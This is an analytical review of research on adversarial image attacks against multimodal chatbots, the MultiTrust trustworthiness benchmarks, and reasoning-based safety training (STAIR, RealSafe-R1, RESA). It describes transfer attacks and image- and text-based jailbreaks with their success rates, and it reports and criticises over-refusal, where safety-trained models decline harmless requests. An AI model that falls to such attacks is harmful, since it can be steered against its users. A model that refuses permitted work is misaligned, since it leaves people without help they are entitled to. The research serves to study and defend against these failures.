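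The image-embedding attack succeeded on 22% of the pictures and the text-description attack on 10%. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble each other more than language models do, so an attack that goes through a small open language model picks up details that do not carry over to Bard's much larger one. Combining encoders helped in a trial with 20 pictures, where single encoders fooled Bard on at most one picture, pairs on two or three, and all three together on four.

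The team then showed the pictures from the image-embedding attack to three other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Main object wrong, unaltered pictures | Main object wrong, altered pictures | Altered pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Bard's image filters, which were meant to block faces and violent or sexual pictures, also proved fallible.

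The paper calls Bard the most robust of the four and ERNIE Bot the least. The comparison is fairer than it may seem, because the team made the pictures without access to Bard's internals and tested the other chatbots on all 100, including those that had not fooled Bard. But the difference of four percentage points between Bard and Bing Chat is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 100, and the order of the others depends on how one treats refusals. Bing Chat often detected the noise and declined to answer. Of the pictures it did describe, it got about 37% wrong.

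ERNIE Bot's 86% is too far from the rest to be chance. ERNIE Bot may have been easy to fool in general, or Baidu's encoder may just have resembled one of the three surrogates. Testing these explanations would require attacking each chatbot with surrogates chosen to suit it, or with a much wider range of surrogates. Some of the same group, without Yang, later tried the wider range on other models. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used twelve versions of CLIP at the same budget to try to make models mention one of five chosen objects. Averaged over the five objects, they succeeded in 86% of attempts on both GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus, 84% on Tencent's Hunyuan and on DeepSeek-VL, 78% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not test ERNIE Bot, but their results give no reason to read its score as a weakness of Chinese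 models in general.

### Attacks on newer models

Models newer than the chatbots of 2023 are also vulnerable. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used 1,000 pictures from the same competition collection and the same perturbation limit of 16/255. They altered each picture to make models describe it like a chosen target picture, and counted a success when GPT-4o rated a model's descriptions of the two as at least 0.5 similar. In August 2026 the attack succeeded on 55.7% to 61.4% of pictures for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rates were slightly higher for two large open Chinese models, at 82.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 87.1% for InternVL3-78B, though the surrogates used to develop the attack included a small InternVL3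 model. The large Qwen model was no more resistant than the 7-billion-parameter version, for which the rate was 82.1%.

These figures are not comparable with those from the Bard study. Steering a model to a particular description is harder than causing a mistake, but counting a similarity of 0.5 as success is a looser test than requiring the model to misidentify the main object.

Newer models seem to resist a fixed attack better. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an existing attack on pictures and their captions succeeded about 69% of the time on the two smallest GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time on their GPT-5 counterparts. Attacks have also improved. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) hid parts of a picture, asked an open model to describe what was left, and concentrated their changes on the regions that most affected the description.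 They report success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models first.

Dong and colleagues had considered adversarial training a poor fit for such large models because it is known to require more computing and reduce accuracy, and may not protect against other kinds of change. They favoured cleaning the picture before it reaches the model, for example with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise. Jia and colleagues tried six simpler cleaning methods, including compression and smoothing, on six commercial models. Applied one at a time, these lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to an average of 68.8%, and the best lowered it to 58.7%. They did not test diffusion-based cleaning on these models. On ordinary image classifiers, however, Liu and colleagues raised their attack's success rate against one diffusion-based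 defence by more than 30 points just by adding surrogates.

### MultiTrust

*MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tests 21 vision-language models, four of them commercial, on 32 tasks covering five aspects of trustworthiness. Yang was the ninth of thirteen authors. The paper's main idea is to separate the risks that pictures carry from the effect that a picture has on a task the model could do from text alone.

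| Aspect | Example of a risk carried by a picture | Example of a text task with a picture added |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Misreading an optical illusion | Answering a factual question next to a misleading picture |
| Robustness | Captioning an adversarial example | Judging the sentiment of unusually worded text |
| Safety | Obeying a harmful request written inside a picture | Resisting a jailbreak written as text |
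| Fairness | Judging someone's professional competence from a photograph | Agreeing or disagreeing with a written stereotype |
| Privacy | Reading out personal details visible in a picture | Revealing personal details from earlier in a conversation |

Many open models followed harmful requests that appeared in an image, even without any other jailbreak technique. InternLM-XC2 did so in 71% of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 80%. GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused nearly all jailbreaks. An untargeted adversarial attack reduced most models' accuracy at captioning simple objects from over 90% to below 20%.

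CogVLM and InternVL-Chat resisted the adversarial images much better than the other models. Both have unusually large encoders that differ from those the team used as surrogates. Zhang and colleagues note that this protection can disappear once an attacker adds the same encoders to the surrogates, so such a test partly measures how much a model's encoder differs from the surrogates. The same doubt applies to the ranking in the Bard study.

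They also argue that teaching a language model to handle pictures can damage its earlier safety alignment. Their evidence comes from two models built on Llama 2, a safety-aligned language model. MiniGPT-4's developers left Llama 2 unchanged, while mPLUG-Owl2's developers trained it further. When a jailbreak was written in a picture, MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of the time and mPLUG-Owl2 only 14.5%. However, mPLUG-Owl2 recognised risks in pictures with 81% accuracy, against 43% for MiniGPT-4, so some of MiniGPT-4's apparent caution may be a failure to read the request. The explanation is plausible, but this one pair of models cannot establish it because they also differ in other ways.

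The clearest results on text tasks come from a privacy test in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The conversation contains several people's personal details, such as passwords, with a reminder to keep them private, and the user then asks for one of them. Qwen-VL-Plus refused 38% of the time when it received only text. It refused 27.87% of the time with an irrelevant picture, such as random noise, a block of colour or an unrelated photograph, and 13% with a relevant one, though it didn't need either picture to answer. Qwen-VL-Plus did badly even without a picture, but MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 fell from refusing every time to 66.78% with an irrelevant picture and 24% with a relevant one, so the effect is not confined to models with weak safeguards.

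### The MultiTrust-X leaderboard

That 2025 paper extends the benchmark and renames it MultiTrust-X. Yang is again ninth of thirteen authors. Half of the paper tests ways of making models safer, and the other half applies the 32 tasks to 30 models. The overall score is an average on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | OpenAI | 78.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76.70 |
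| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 76.61 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 72.76 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Microsoft | 66.29 |
| GLM-4v-9B | Zhipu AI | 63.90 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | Alibaba | 63.51 |
| Hunyuan-V | Tencent | 61.64 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | 59.60 |
| DeepSeek-VL | DeepSeek | 58.93 |

The best Chinese model is about nine points behind the fourth-placed American one. But Google's model scored below three of the four Chinese models shown, so country of origin explains less than the table might suggest. Zhang and colleagues attribute OpenAI and Anthropic's lead to their work on safety alignment, and point out that Phi-3.5-Vision, the highest-placed open model, also had careful safety training before its release. General ability also correlated with the overall score, at 0.69 across the 30 models.

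Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual aspects. Qwen-VL-Plus and Hunyuan-V are less than two points apart overall, but Qwen-VL-Plus scored 36.64 on adversarial robustness and 82.95 on bias and preference, while Hunyuan-V scored 73.55 and 35.93. The average is therefore little help in choosing between them for a particular job. It gives equal weight to ten sub-aspects, whose scores come from measures as different as accuracy, refusal rates and correlations. One fairness task uses a p-value from a statistical test, which depends on the number of pictures as well as on how biased the model is.

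Refusals also count in a model's favour in eleven of the 32 tasks, all in safety, fairness and privacy, so a model that refuses too often can appear trustworthy in those categories. The truthfulness tasks only partly offset this.

GPT-4 graded many of the open-ended answers and could have scored OpenAI's models too high. The team compared its ratings with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that GPT-4 ranked the answers much as people did, but it could still have scored one family of models slightly too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is better evidence against a large bias, since it came within two points of GPT-4V without being an OpenAI model, though a small bias could still decide the order of the top three.

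The more practical limit is that the MultiTrust-X leaderboard covers models from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to their successors. MultiTrust-X appeared in August 2025, but its top-ranked model was GPT-4V, which the team had attacked in October 2023. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of jailbreaks that use pictures and text, covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but jailbreaks are only one of MultiTrust's ten sub-aspects.

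## Safety alignment through reasoning: STAIR, RealSafe-R1 and RESA, 2025

In 2025 the Tsinghua group moved from testing models to publishing its own safety alignment methods. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests immediately. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, so this training mainly changes how answers begin. If a jailbreak gets the model past the opening without a refusal, the model often gives the whole answer.

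*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to write out what a request involves and what harm could follow before it decides whether to help. The method is for text-only models. The paper appeared in February 2025 and later at the machine-learning conference ICML. Yang is sixth of its ten authors.

### How STAIR trains a model

Training starts with just under 20,000 worked examples, about half on harmful requests and half on ordinary ones. GPT-4o wrote each one as a series of titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer, which is a short refusal if the request is harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model the format.

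The model then produces its own training material through a tree search. Each branch of the tree is a reasoning step. From a partial chain of reasoning, the model writes four possible next steps, continues from one of them to a final answer, and scores that answer. The program passes the score back to every step on the path, so a step's value reflects the answers it tends to lead to. It makes 200 such passes for each prompt, and at each fork it follows the step with the highest

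v + 1.5 · √(ln N / n)

where v is the step's value so far, n is the number of earlier visits to it, and N is the number of visits to the step before it. The second term is large for steps with few visits, which keeps the search from settling too early.

The score has to combine safety, S, and helpfulness, H, each between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues wanted every safe answer to outrank every unsafe one. They also wanted helpfulness to raise the score of a safe answer and lower that of an unsafe one, since a more useful answer to a harmful request does more damage. Finally, the score should rise one for one with either S or H when the other is held at a suitable value.

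They assume that the effect of helpfulness on the score depends only on safety, which gives R = F(S)·H + G(S). If R rises one for one with H when S = 1, then F(1) = 1. If R rises one for one with S when H = −1, then G(S) = S + F(S), apart from a constant. The simplest choice, F(S) = S, gives

R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2)

Because H is never below −1, H + 2 always lies between 1 and 3. R therefore has the same sign as S, and any safe answer scores above any unsafe one.

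| Answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer to a harmful request | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Refusal | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Safe, useful answer | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

Adding S and H would not work, because the harmful answer would score 0, the same as a safe but useless answer. Adding detail to the harmful answer would also raise its score.

The guarantee applies to final answers but not to reasoning steps, because a step's value is an average. A step that leads to the safe, useful answer nine times in ten and to the harmful one otherwise has an average value of 2.22, which is higher than that of a step that always leads to a refusal.

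A bigger weakness is that the model supplies both scores itself. It rates its answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and as safe or unsafe, and the program rescales the ratings. This avoids paying for an outside judge, but the reward cannot penalise harm that the model fails to recognise. It can also encourage over-refusal (declining harmless requests). If the model wrongly marks the safe, useful answer in the table as unsafe, its score changes from 2.8 to −2.8. Refusing scores better on average once the model makes that mistake more than about 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model's ratings are more reliable because it reasons before giving them, but they do not measure how often the ratings are right.

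To learn from the search, the model needs pairs of steps that continue the same partial reasoning but differ clearly in value. The team trains it on these pairs with DPO, a form of preference optimization that minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β·log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

Here a is the better step and b the worse one, π is the probability the model currently assigns to a step, and π₀ is the probability it assigned at the start of the round. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely. The improved model then runs a new search on new prompts, and the process repeats for a total of three rounds.

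The search trees also provide the data for a reward model that rates partial and complete reasoning. When answering, the system can generate several complete answers and keep the highest-rated one, or use beam search, which keeps only the best candidates after each step.

### Results and ablations

The main test was StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o grades the answers, and a "goodness" score of 1 means the model gave no harmful help. The team averaged the results for two jailbreaks. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request, while a version of PAP wraps the request in a misleading justification.

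| Stage of training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| After the worked examples | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| After round 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The examples from GPT-4o produced about half of the total gain for Llama and three quarters of it for Qwen, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise self-improvement. Just asking the original Llama model to reason step by step did not help, and its goodness was 0.38. Ordinary DPO on the team's full dataset reached 0.51, and SACPO, an earlier method designed to balance safety and helpfulness, reached 0.73.

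Llama also became more useful on ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, its win rate rose from 25.6% to 38.7%, whereas standard DPO lowered it to 15.3%. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by about two points for Llama and fell by about two points for Qwen.

The ablations, all on Llama, show that repeating the search mattered more than scoring individual steps. In the first round, training on pairs of steps gave a goodness score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for pairs of complete answers. Using all the prompts in a single round gave 0.73, compared with 0.88 from three rounds. Training three times as long on the first round's data gave 0.67, so the later gains did not come just from more training.

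With beam search, which chose among several candidates at each step, STAIR's Llama model scored 0.939, against 0.936 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. On 313 requests, a difference that small is a tie. Without beam search, STAIR's model scored 0.880.

The team also compared STAIR with deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a reasoning model to consult written safety policies before it answers. They reproduced the method on two open reasoning models of the same size. The better of these scored 0.58 against PAIR and 0.59 against PAP, while STAIR scored 0.79 and 0.97. However, the reproduction used only supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of reinforcement learning may have limited its performance.

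### Tests by other teams

A model can do well against ready-made jailbreaks and still fail when an attacker adapts to it, as many image-classifier defences did. In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested STAIR with two attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's answers. The attacks succeeded in 28% and 52% of attempts. The average of 40% is poor for a safety method, but it was lower than the averages for OpenAI's o1 (55%) and o3-mini (54%).

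In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) ran PAIR directly against STAIR's Llama model and had three automatic judges score the answers. Their scores for the same test were 0.42, 0.68 and 0.88, so a StrongReject score means little unless the judge is named. The original Llama model scored lower with every judge, at 0.26, 0.45 and 0.58, which supports the claim that STAIR helps.

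Cao and colleagues' results reverse the ranking of STAIR and deliberative alignment. On jailbreaks written against GPT-4o mini, their reproduction of deliberative alignment scored 0.85 and STAIR scored 0.68. On PAP, the scores were 0.96 and 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.85 and 0.94 on the same two tests. It is still unclear which method is safer, because each team probably had more practice with its own methods and neither team's reproduction of deliberative alignment is OpenAI's system.

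Over-refusal is a clearer problem. XSTest, a common test for it, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The STAIR paper reports results only for the unsafe prompts, on which refusals rose to 99%. Cao and colleagues found that STAIR's Llama model answered 64.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 93.6% for the original model. Zhao and colleagues measured 86.0% after training on STAIR's worked examples and 71.6% after the three rounds of DPO, which suggests that DPO improved safety partly by making the model refuse more. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but both found over-refusal. The STAIR paper's own results may also show it. In the third round, Qwen's score on a privacy test fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the paper attributes a similar fall in SACPO's score to over-refusal.

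Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, applied STAIR to four newer models that already reasoned before answering. They chose difficult prompts, so the rates are high even without STAIR. STAIR reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 53.8%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.3%. Phi-4-Reasoning barely changed on either measure. GPT-OSS-20B became no safer, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 44.9% to 68.6%.

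They also doubt that the written reasoning drives the decision. In the four models before any such training, a simple classifier could predict from the internal state at the first token of reasoning whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. After STAIR training, the early signal remained, and the reasoning contained fewer changes of direction that affected the answer. These findings cast more doubt on STAIR's explanation of its success than on the success itself. Training on written reasoning may improve how a model first reads a request, even if the reasoning it then writes has little effect on its decision.

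### RealSafe-R1

In April 2025, three of Yang's co-authors on STAIR, Yichi Zhang, Yao Huang and Yinpeng Dong, followed it with *RealSafe-R1*, a method for models that already reason (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025). Working with Zihao Zeng, Dongbai Li and Zhijie Deng, they retrained five smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model. Yang is not an author.

The team noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned a risk in its reasoning and then complied. They instructed it to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, gave it harmful prompts, and kept only the responses that ended in an explicit refusal. This produced 15,000 training examples, 10,000 from direct requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks. They had tried giving the model written policies, as in deliberative alignment, but it sometimes reasoned that a harmful request belonged in a more permissive category.

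One pass of supervised fine-tuning on these examples made the models much safer. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the harmfulness score on StrongReject fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR and from 0.61 to 0.10 under PAP. Its average on five general benchmarks rose from 69.7 to 70.3. The rise came from a truthfulness test. The average of the other four, on mathematics, science and coding, fell by only about a point, so the paper's claim to have preserved reasoning ability is fair.

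The cost was over-refusal, as the XSTest results show (in percent, before and after training):

| Model size | Safe prompts fully answered | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78.4 → 18.4 | 35.5 → 85.5 |
| 7 billion | 90.0 → 9.6 | 35.5 → 98.0 |
| 8 billion | 90.8 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 87.0 |
| 14 billion | 94.0 → 74.8 | 24.5 → 87.0 |
| 32 billion | 94.0 → 79.2 | 26.5 → 81.0 |

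Even for the largest model, the increase in refusals of safe prompts is hard to call slight, as Zhang and colleagues do. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 88.8% of the safe prompts, so it hardly distinguished them from the unsafe ones. One of the refused prompts was about how best to execute a risky plan. Larger models did better, but size cannot explain the gap between the 7-billion version, which is based on Qwen, and the 8-billion version, which is based on Llama.

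Methods from other groups have the same problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that one model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and to 36.4% with STAR-1. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 model that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

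The RealSafe-R1 team suspect that their models over-refuse because the training data contained no harmless requests. But this cannot fully explain over-refusal, since about half of STAIR's prompts were ordinary requests. Harmless examples may need to look dangerous to help much. Cao and colleagues trained a model to draft a summary of its answer and then check the draft for harm. More than half of their 80,000 examples were harmless, and many of those imitated jailbreaks. The resulting Llama model answered 97.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, which suggests that reasoning about safety need not lead to over-refusal. It was also safer than STAIR on average, although its training data included some of the attacks used to test it.

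### RESA and the MultiTrust-X experiments

Yang's next paper on the subject, MultiTrust-X, returned to vision-language models. In its second half, Zhang and colleagues applied eight existing safety and reliability methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with weak safeguards. None improved every aspect of trustworthiness. An adversarially trained version of the CLIP image encoder raised adversarial robustness from 28.45 to 75.00, but lowered basic truthfulness, which includes recognising objects and reasoning about a scene, from 54.06 to 45.56. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the robust encoder passing less visual detail to the language model.

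Training on VLGuard, a set of 2,000 safety examples that are mostly direct refusals, made the model resist nearly all jailbreaks, but it also made the model start many answers with an apology when the risk was low. The team asked GPT-4o to add reasoning to these examples without changing their answers, then trained one model on each version. The model trained with reasoning scored 70.03 on basic perception, against 66.05 for the one trained on direct refusals, and 54.97 against 50.79 on harder visual inference. Its scores on three jailbreak tests were at most 1.25 points lower. This is the group's cleanest evidence for training with reasoning, because the two datasets differed in little else. But the model had scored 61.27 on visual inference before either kind of training, so adding reasoning recovered only part of the loss.

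Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA) combines this training with the robust encoder. It raised LLaVA's overall MultiTrust-X score from 48.45 to 69.66, above every other open model on the leaderboard. The table compares versions of RESA with the original model and VLGuard.

| Model | Overall | Basic truthfulness | Unfamiliar kinds of input | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
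| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.45 | 54.06 | 74.12 | 28.45 | 37.37 |
| VLGuard (direct refusals) | 67.40 | 47.95 | 75.54 | 34.44 | 97.63 |
| RESA, safety data only | 65.25 | 44.69 | 66.71 | 33.81 | 99.14 |
| The same with the robust encoder | 69.66 | 41.73 | 59.83 | 76.04 | 98.97 |
| RESA, safety and general data | 66.29 | 54.45 | 65.38 | 36.14 | 98.66 |
| The same with the robust encoder | 68.00 | 45.23 | 56.47 | 75.96 | 97.68 |

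The model with the record score is worse than the original at describing images. Its basic truthfulness fell by 12 points, and its performance on unfamiliar kinds of input fell by 14. Its score for resisting misleading questions and images, which the table omits, fell from 48.41 to 32.63.

Reasoning also contributed little to the record score. The overall score averages ten sub-aspects, so the encoder's 42-point gain in adversarial robustness adds about 4.2 points, nearly the whole difference between 65.25 and 69.66. VLGuard scored higher than RESA when both used the ordinary encoder. The team did not report results for VLGuard with the robust encoder, a combination that might have beaten RESA.

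The way GPT-4o wrote the reasoning may also encourage over-refusal. For the safety examples, it was instructed to look for risks and had to write reasoning that led to a predetermined answer. In one example, the user wants to share a picture of a book about the Middle East peace process to raise awareness. The added reasoning lists ways this could cause harassment or spread misinformation, and the answer is a refusal.

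For most uses, the version with 10,000 general examples and the ordinary encoder looks better, even though its overall score is three points below the record. It resists jailbreaks almost as well and keeps the original model's basic truthfulness, but an attacker who alters the picture can still fool it easily.
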